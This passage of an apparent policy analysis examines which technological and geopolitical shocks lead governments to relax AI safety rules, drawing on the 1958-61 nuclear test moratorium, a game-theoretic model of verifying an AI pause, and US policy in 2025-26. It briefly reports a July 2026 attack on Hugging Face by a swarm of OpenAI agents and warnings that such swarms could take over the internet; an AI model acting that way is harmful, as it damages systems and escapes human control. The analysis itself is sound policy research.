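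The argument is weaker for the capabilities that matter most. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Kimi K3's release. The British and American testers gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far each model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on average, and the leading American models scored 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws.

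In those tests, the American models ran without the safeguards used in their public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. A rule that keeps safeguards on the American models was therefore still blocking attacks that the best open model could not carry out. Even a four-month delay has some value if software companies use it to fix the flaws that stronger models can find.

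Kimi K3's release also shows how an open model can create pressure for new restrictions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and a former White House adviser, wrote that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" for companies that use Chinese open-weight models, for example through official warnings about hidden backdoors. He later said he had meant this as a prediction. Sacks called the idea "completely unacceptable". More than 200 startups and investors organised against a ban because Kimi K3 cost about a third as much to use as its American rivals. When many businesses depend on an open model, they have a direct interest in opposing rules against it.

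The House committee favors restriction. It compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Removing that equipment later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committee wants the government to find out where Chinese models are running. It also wants an American alternative, because it found that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. The second recommendation matters more here, because subsidies for American open-weight developers would speed up development, and exempting those developers from safety duties so that they can compete would relax regulation.

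### An apparent advance in safety

If officials believe AI has become easier to control, they may see the rules as a burden with no benefit. In the worked example for the race models, lowering the added risk from 15% to 10% encouraged racing more than the foreign shock did. There is far less real-world evidence for this kind of trigger than for a rival's leap.

The closest case is the US government's decision to lift export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, after the company added more safeguards. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) mentions the decision in passing. The sequence suggests that the safeguards persuaded the government, but lobbying or commercial motives may also have played a part. It is also unclear whether the decision relaxed regulation. If the government had made the safeguards a condition, Anthropic met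 a requirement that stayed the same. It would be a relaxation if the government accepted safeguards that fell short, or promised not to impose such controls on later models.

Officials can also take reassurance from a document that contains a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said in the same sentence that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone could quote half of that sentence to argue for either dropping a rule or making it stricter.

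A real advance can lead to tighter rules because it gives a regulator something specific to require. A legislature can hardly order companies to use a monitoring method that doesn't exist. Once one company has shown that a method works at a reasonable cost, other companies have less excuse not to use it. For instance, Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators, and a government could turn that promise into a legal duty for every frontier developer.

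Before treating a safety advance as a likely trigger, an analyst should check whether independent testers have confirmed it, whether it is likely to work on the next generation of models, and whether all the leading developers use it. A method that makes only one company's models safer is a poor reason to free its competitors from a rule. Politicians may still cite it, especially if they already wanted to drop the rule.

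### Questions for a new breakthrough

Leaders have to notice a breakthrough before they can react to it. R1 was released on 20 January but became a political event only when the stock market reacted on 27 January, so a government's reaction time should be counted from the later date. Automated research is harder to see because companies hold the evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A closed hearing or classified briefing could turn a secret advance into a trigger, and outsiders might learn only that the meeting had taken place.

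**Does it change the lead over China that leaders believe they have?** The best baseline is an estimate officials have already given, such as Sacks's six to nine months. A new Chinese model consistent with that range gives them no new reason to act, even if it briefly tops a leaderboard. If the same officials start saying the lead is two months, or that China has caught up, the estimated probability of relaxation should rise, whether or not Epoch AI's figures have changed.

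**Can others copy it?** Relaxing regulation makes most strategic sense for an advance that the country can keep to itself. American companies can study a rival's open model and close part of the gap without any change in the rules. If the breakthrough is American and easy to steal or distil, faster development gives only a short advantage, and the case for compulsory security grows.

**Would the existing rules slow the response?** A government trying to catch up with a rival gains more from cheaper electricity, more chips or tighter export controls than from dropping disclosure rules. It would be more likely to drop a compulsory waiting period or a limit on internal research. If no such rule exists and officials still blame regulation for the rival's success, they probably held that view before the breakthrough, so their earlier promises are a better basis for a forecast than the breakthrough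 itself.

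## Judging geopolitical shocks as triggers

A geopolitical shock can change what a government expects from its rivals even if nobody has built a better AI model. Four kinds of shock might lead to looser safety rules: the breakdown of an agreement to hold back, a rival's announcement of a crash programme, a war or acute crisis, and an attack carried out with AI. Frontier AI is too new to offer many examples, so much of the evidence comes from the Cold War, when governments also had to decide how much danger to accept to keep up with a rival.

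### How the nuclear test moratorium broke down

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of radioactive fallout turned people against the tests, especially after an American explosion in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A halt to testing is a closer parallel to a pause in AI development than most arms agreements are, because it would protect public health as well as slow the arms race.

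The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. That summer, experts from both sides meeting in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most explosions above a certain size. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year once treaty talks began on 31 October. But a week into the talks, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing.

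No treaty backed the moratorium. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). Negotiators came close to a partial treaty in the spring of 1960, but lost the chance after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

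When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume nuclear testing. A panel of experts recommended doing so unless the test-ban talks made timely progress, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, but Kennedy hesitated. The United States might therefore have resumed testing eventually even without the Soviet tests, but they still count as a trigger because they determined when it resumed.

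In July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to resume nuclear testing. The weapons designer Andrei Sakharov was the only person at the Kremlin meeting to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet military wanted data, most urgently for missile defence, and Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions over the status of West Berlin. They also thought Moscow had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

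Soviet preparations began well before the decision. An American official quoted in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* estimated that the logistics had started in the spring of 1961 and that design work had gone on since 1958. A country can therefore keep to a moratorium while preparing to leave it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 1961 | The Soviet Union announces that it is resuming tests. |
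| 3 September 1961 | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, propose an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. |
| 5 September 1961 | After three Soviet tests, Kennedy orders underground tests. |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy announces that atmospheric tests will follow. |
| 25 April 1962 | American atmospheric tests begin in the Pacific. |
| 5 August 1963 | The three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty. |

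Kennedy gave up the least dangerous part of the restraint on nuclear testing first. *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (Kennedy, 1961) stressed that the underground tests would produce no fallout. He waited almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion before testing in the atmosphere, although the Joint Chiefs pressed him to move faster. In late September their chairman, Lemnitzer, argued in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara* that the Soviet tests had changed the politics of testing. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the country would be safe without atmospheric tests.

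Kennedy explained his choice in a televised address, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He estimated that the new fallout would have about 1% of the effect of natural radiation. He regretted putting even one more person's health at risk, but thought a decline in American nuclear strength would endanger hundreds of millions. The day after the Soviet announcement, the White House had called American weapons "wholly adequate" (American Presidency Project, 1961). In the address, Kennedy acknowledged that the Soviet tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but he worried that another Soviet series could change the balance if the West did not test in reply.

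He planned to finish the atmospheric tests within two or three months, but they ran until 3 November. This is only one case, but it gives analysts reason to be wary when a government promises that a relaxation will be short.

Cooperation continued after the collapse. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders keener on a deal, but they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but according to Burr and Montford it also made underground tests routine.

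The breakdown also led Kennedy to set stricter conditions for any later agreement. He said in 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) paused some tests to help the talks but again ruled out an indefinite halt. If an AI agreement broke down, a government might similarly relax its rules for a year or two and then accept a narrower agreement that it could verify.

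### Why an AI pause becomes harder to keep

A secret AI training run would be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, so a pause in AI development would depend even more on inspections. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models such a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If its own research moves at speed a, the gap in capability is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower catches a leader that has stopped in

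ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader, and only its own slower research covers the last stretch. If diffusion initially supplies 80% of its progress, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and worked out the contribution of diffusion from it, so the catch-up time is an assumption.

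If both countries pause, the gap stays the same but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. It takes 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has that long to detect the cheating and restart its own programme.

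Gan then asks whether inspections could deter cheating on terms both countries would accept. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while its rival, still paused, gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.

Let m be the rate at which inspectors catch a cheat, per month, and w the number of months available to respond. Cheating doesn't pay if m is at least

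ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) / w, or 0.383 / w.

At the start, the response time w is 12 months, so the monitoring level m must be about 0.032 to deter cheating. Inspectors then have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough because a country that is caught loses so much. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. This limits m to 0.056, which deters cheating only while the response time is at least 6.89 months. The response time falls to that level at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than fund the inspections.

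| Change to Gan's example | Response time needed, including any restart delay | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
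| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | never |

With half-price monitoring, the example stops at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up.

Governments were slow to restart in 1961. Kennedy took almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, while in Gan's example a delay of more than about five months makes the pause impossible from the start. Kennedy said that laboratories could not keep their best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen. AI companies could probably restart faster, since they would still be running their chips for customers.

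The follower in Gan's model is also much weaker than China appears to be. Its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. By MUFG's estimates, China has about a fifth of America's frontier computing power. If a country with that much computing power starts six months behind and learns nothing from the leader, Gan's formula gives an initial catch-up time of 8.7 months. The pause could then hold only until about month five, and diffusion would shorten it further.

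Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values in the example, and the result depends heavily on them. With the catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The monitoring cost also covers only resources, and not the fear of exposing weaknesses, which made Khrushchev resist inspectors.

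The more reliable result is that a pause comes under more strain as computing power accumulates, even if both sides comply and the visible gap stays the same. An analyst should therefore worry more about an agreement as it ages, unless inspections get cheaper or the two sides also limit their chips. The US–China dialogue of 2026 has not produced a pause of this kind, so the model can't be tested on an AI agreement.

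### What Sputnik changed

The closest historical match for a rival's crash programme is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Many American politicians took it as proof that their country was losing a race. Senator Lyndon Johnson said that whoever controlled space would have "total control over the earth", according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*. This is the winner-takes-all belief in the race models.

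Eisenhower thought the alarm over Sputnik was excessive. His deputy defence secretary told him that the US Army could have launched a satellite at least a year earlier if it had used its Redstone rocket. Sputnik also made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. Washington did not yet understand that Soviet engineers needed such powerful rockets partly because they couldn't make their instruments light.

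After Sputnik, Eisenhower agreed to more military spending than he thought necessary, although he cut back larger proposals. He appointed a science adviser, and in February 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, *The Sputnik surprise*). Congress created NASA that July and passed a law in September to train more scientists and engineers. Federal research spending rose sharply for about a decade, according to *Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015).

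All of this was acceleration, and neither historical account describes a suspension of safety rules. That is only weak evidence that none occurred, because neither account examined the question.

The shock also strengthened people who favoured restraint. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a large expansion of nuclear weapons, but Eisenhower turned to more moderate scientists. According to Wang, he knew they were more sympathetic to a nuclear test ban. They helped make the case that a ban could work, and Eisenhower offered the moratorium less than 11 months after Sputnik. The same government sped up its space programme while restraining its nuclear one, in response to the same rival.

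Historians disagree about how widespread the fear was. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic, and that politicians and journalists created much of the crisis. Defence companies and scientists joined in because they saw a chance to get more government money. If that is right, an analyst should pay more attention to whom the president asks to interpret a shock than to public anxiety after it.

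No government has yet had its AI rules tested by a rival announcing a crash programme. RAND's war games about a Chinese programme and the response to Sputnik both suggest that such an announcement would be much more likely to make a government speed up development than relax safety rules, unless officials believed a particular rule was holding back their response.

### War and wartime reasoning

Two crises had opposite effects on efforts to restrain nuclear testing and weapons. The Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a reason to end the testing moratorium in 1961, because he wanted to show that he would take risks. After the Cuban missile crisis, he and Kennedy wrote to each other about renewing work on arms control. Timing may explain the difference. A government can show resolve by dropping a restraint during a confrontation, but leaders who have just avoided a war may fear the weapons more than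 they fear each other.

A government can also adopt wartime reasoning before a war starts. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, sent senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. He told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly are greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully behave as intended.

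The memo contains procedures based on this attitude. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, alongside slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks".

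Most of this concerns how the military uses AI. It is not a general relaxation of frontier safety rules, because it does not change what developers must do before releasing a model to the public. A waiver would come closer if it excused a developer from a safety test that the military normally requires of suppliers. The memo also orders officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days, which uses the government's buying power to press companies to drop their own commitments to limit military use.

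The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the memo, so the war can't have caused it. Hegseth cited the speed of commercial AI and a race with America's adversaries as his reasons. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that another motive was Under Secretary Emil Michael's view that the department had long underused AI.

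The dates also make it hard to tell what the war changed. Several of Hegseth's deadlines fell after the fighting began. New standards for choosing models were due by 9 April, the contract language by 8 July and the first project demonstrations by 9 July. Someone who saw the new contract terms appear that summer could easily mistake them for a response to the war.

To show that the war caused a relaxation, an analyst would need a decision that went beyond the January orders and evidence that the fighting prompted it. A waiver that cited an urgent operation would qualify, but only the board's records could show how often it granted one. Civilian policy offers little support for such an effect, since the White House's voluntary testing order and Illinois's safety law both came after the war began. The war may have changed how the military used its new powers, but its effect on rules for frontier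 developers is unproven.

Lower standards could also weaken the military. Khlaaf and Myers West argued this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), before Hegseth wrote his memo. They warned that adversaries could exploit flaws in hastily adopted AI systems, and that unreliable systems could lead commanders into tactical and strategic mistakes. The damage could spread to civilian systems, because engineers often use military safety standards as precedents for them.

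Khlaaf and Myers West's main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed ways to decide how much risk from nuclear power was acceptable. He proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. They conclude from his work that a country in an arms race can still set explicit safety limits, and that elected governments, rather than the people who build the technology, should choose them.

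The example is less persuasive for weapons than for power stations, since Kennedy accepted more fallout to keep up with Soviet weapons. Their argument is strongest for systems whose failure could kill people or expose a network to an enemy, and it doesn't show that every test is worth the delay. Hegseth's memo doesn't distinguish these systems from others. It estimates neither the risk of delay nor the risk of misalignment, so its ranking of the two is a judgement without published evidence.

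### An attack carried out with AI

After an AI-enabled attack, officials would have reason to think that AI is more dangerous and that having the best systems matters more. In the race models, the first belief leads to more caution and the second to less. RAND's war games suggest that the response would depend on whom officials blamed.

How the attacker obtained the AI would matter too. The obvious remedy would be stricter safeguards if criminals had used an American company's public model, or tighter security at AI companies if a foreign state had stolen the model. The argument for faster development would be clearest if a state had attacked with its own system, because restricting American developers would do nothing to stop that state.

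Even then, the first relaxation would probably be narrow. The military could waive its own tests without asking Congress, where no statute requires them. Civilian officials might also shorten the period in which the government has early access to new models, so that people defending power grids or hospitals could use them sooner. Repealing a state disclosure law would take longer and help those defenders less.

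Leaders may also feel compelled to respond to intimidation even if the balance of power hasn't changed. In August 1961 the White House called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" and expressed full confidence in American weapons, yet Kennedy ordered new tests five days later. An attack that did little damage could have a similar effect if leaders saw it as a test of their will. This is an inference from a nuclear case, since no known AI-enabled attack has led a government to relax its frontier safety rules.

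### Ranking the shocks

The table ranks the shocks by the strength of the evidence that they lead governments to relax safety restraints.

| Rank | Shock | Best evidence | AI precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breakdown of an agreement | Official records show the United States resuming tests in stages after the Soviet Union did. | None |
| 2 | War or acute crisis | Berlin encouraged testing, but Cuba encouraged a treaty. | The Iran war, with no proven effect on frontier rules |
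| 3 | Rival's crash programme | Sputnik led to money and new institutions, and a test moratorium followed. | None |
| 4 | AI-enabled attack | War games show players disagreeing according to whom they blame. | None known |

A shock's rank is a poor guide to how soon it might happen. The best-documented shock is the breakdown of a pause agreement between the United States and China, so it matters to a forecast for the next few months only if the two countries first agree to a pause. A new war or crisis could come at any time.

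Before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, both militaries had been pressing for new tests, and the Soviet Union had spent months preparing its test sites. A shock is more likely to lead a government to relax regulation quickly if powerful officials already want to do so and have the legal authority to order it. In the United States in 2026, the military's internal testing rules fit these conditions much better than the state laws on frontier developers do.

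## What moved United States policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump argued throughout 2025 and 2026 that the United States had to beat China in AI, but his policy on AI safety changed. In 2025 his administration removed federal safety rules and attacked state ones. From the spring of 2026 it mostly added controls. Rivalry with China alone can't explain the change, because Trump cited it before and after.

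The table lists the main decisions. "Voluntary" means a company breaks no law by refusing, and "informal" means the government acted without a published rule.

| Date | Decision | Preceding event | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's safety order | Change of government | Looser |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Trump's order of 23 January | Acceleration, with less federal scrutiny |
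| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Senate refuses to block such laws, and California passes one | Attempted loosening |
| 21 May 2026 | Postponement of the testing order | Calls to Trump from technology leaders | Tightening delayed |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 on testing | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos | Tighter, voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Dispute over the models' safeguards | Tighter, binding |
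| 30 June 2026 | End of those controls | Negotiations with Anthropic | Looser |
| July 2026 | Control over who gets new models | Launch of a government clearinghouse | Tighter, informal |
| 13–14 September 2026 | Rejection of a slowdown | Appeal by company heads | No change |
| 24 September 2026 | US–China dialogue on AI | Summit in Washington | No change in rules |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Hacking by AI agents, and the slowdown appeal | Tighter, voluntary |
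| 19 November 2026 | Trump's speech at APEC | Summit in Shenzhen | No change |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines for the accord | Two months without a timetable | Tighter, voluntary |

### The loosening of 2025

The repeal of Biden's order followed from Trump's election. Trump had promised it during the campaign, and a Brookings Institution scholar quoted in FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* expected it before he took office. He said the order hindered innovation. DeepSeek's R1 came out too late to have influenced the decision.

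The form of the repeal also suggests that a change of government caused it. Trump repealed Biden's order through one titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A new president does not need a foreign threat to justify rescinding a predecessor's orders. The repeal also removed less than the rhetoric suggested. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, counts only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in Biden's order.

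The AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025 because Trump had set a 180-day schedule for it in January. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. Trump also created a programme that month to sell complete American AI systems to allies, according to *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026). The programme supported faster development without changing any safety rules.

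Trump issued the executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws because Congress was unwilling to override the states. In the summer, the Senate had removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill after opponents argued that the ban would endanger children online, as K-12 Dive reported. California then passed its frontier law in September.

The administration argued that differing state rules would hold American companies back in the race. But by Alexander's figures, the state frontier laws delay developers by only days, so a struggle over who gets to regulate AI explains the order better than a need for speed.

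### Claude Mythos as a counter-trigger

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, mainly large technology companies and banks, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms.

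Officials agreed that Mythos was a problem but at first disagreed about what to do. Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre to evaluate models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. Meanwhile, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

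Mythos fits the definition of a counter-trigger well. After repealing Biden's order, the administration went more than 16 months without a testing order, then issued one within two months of the Mythos announcement. The order's content also matches the event, since Executive Order 14409 has the government judge models by their hacking ability, and most of its other provisions concern defending computer networks. General worry about AI would probably have produced an order that also covered biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

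### The order Trump postponed and then signed

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also called the lead "very substantial" and credited AI with creating jobs.

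The most obvious alternative explanation is lobbying. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March, called Trump that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build frontier models, made similar calls. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. But on the call he told Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to Kahn's summary of press reports.

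Someone familiar with the decision gave a third explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes that remark and points out that the leaked draft already ruled out any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. The drafters had foreseen Sacks's objection and answered it in the text, but the order still failed that day.

The objection had some merit, because the draft reportedly allowed the government up to 90 days of access before a model's release. That is 37% of an eight-month lead. However, companies could refuse, and the delay would affect only the release of finished models. Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the order but accepted that participating companies would release their models later than others. They also doubted that the Commerce Department's centre had enough staff. One policy analyst had counted six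 new models in three months.

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. It gave the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier outline (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The new text also required the commerce secretary to work through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Otherwise the signed order was "nearly identical" to the draft that Politico published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026).

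Judging by the two versions, the lobbying achieved little. It delayed the order by 12 days and may have cut 60 days from a voluntary testing period. It did not produce the ban on compulsory licensing, which was already in the draft. The White House text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "trusted partners", such as banks or utilities, so the government could still see a model well over a month before the public does.

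The shorter window weakened the new arrangement, but the arrangement did not relax regulation, because companies previously had no duty to submit their models. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, saying that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

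Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum that directed the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and required the systems they adopted to be reliable and controllable.

### Control without a published rule

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including any who worked for Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 completely.

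The stated reason for the export controls was national security. Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards that kept the models from helping with cyberattacks. According to Garekar, the government relied on export law because it had no AI safety law. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

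Hostility to Anthropic may have made the government's treatment of the company harsher, but security concerns explain why OpenAI faced limits too. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Kahn noted in May that the White House had examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less closely, although it was almost as capable as Mythos in tests. But two weeks after the action against Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June and received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the export controls were a step towards common standards for reviewing frontier models.

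In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order had called for. According to people familiar with the plans cited in CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), companies would now need explicit government approval for the partners who received new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen those partners themselves. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that companies still decided when and how to launch.

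The official was right about the law, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose access to its own market would hesitate to refuse a request. Sacks had warned in May that voluntary testing would turn into licensing, perhaps under another president. Something close to that happened within two months, while Trump was still president. The Center for American Progress, which usually opposes Trump, also calls the result a licensing system, and objects mainly to the secrecy and to the president's freedom to favour some companies.

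These controls are hard to explain if fear of China drives American policy. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. The controls delayed Anthropic by 18 days and OpenAI by 12, longer than the few days estimated for the state disclosure laws that the administration was attacking. Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model yet, came out in the same week as the reports about Gold Eagle. Sacks warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". The administration still finished its testing framework two and a half weeks later.

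### The companies ask to slow down

Pressure for a slowdown had been building inside the companies since the summer. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

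Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay that called for AI development to slow immediately. He argued that AI was getting better at building its own successors, and he pointed to an attack on the company Hugging Face in July by a swarm of OpenAI agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. He wanted third-party evaluators inside AI companies, common standards among democracies, and negotiations with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support.

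Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and he wanted to keep the American lead over China. On 14 September he called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate.

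Only some of these arguments concern China. If the danger is a hoax, slowing down gains nothing even without a rival, and if the government's existing powers are enough, it needs no new rules. Trump also asked why business leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them, which suggests that he distrusted their motives. Sacks also distrusted their motives. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, and told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models scared them.

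Sacks's advice does not account for competition between the companies. Amodei argued that one company acting alone would not be enough, and in Gan's model most of the danger remains if only one lab slows down.

Trump may also have had a financial motive for refusing. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that share prices fell on the morning of Monday 14 September on news that AI growth might slow. Trump had first refused on Sunday, so the fall can't have caused that refusal. It may have made his tone harsher on Monday, when he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a live event and repeated that the danger was a hoax.

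### An accord at home and a dialogue with China

Within two weeks of calling the danger of AI a hoax, Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September and set up a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits. The two leaders also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Around the same time, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

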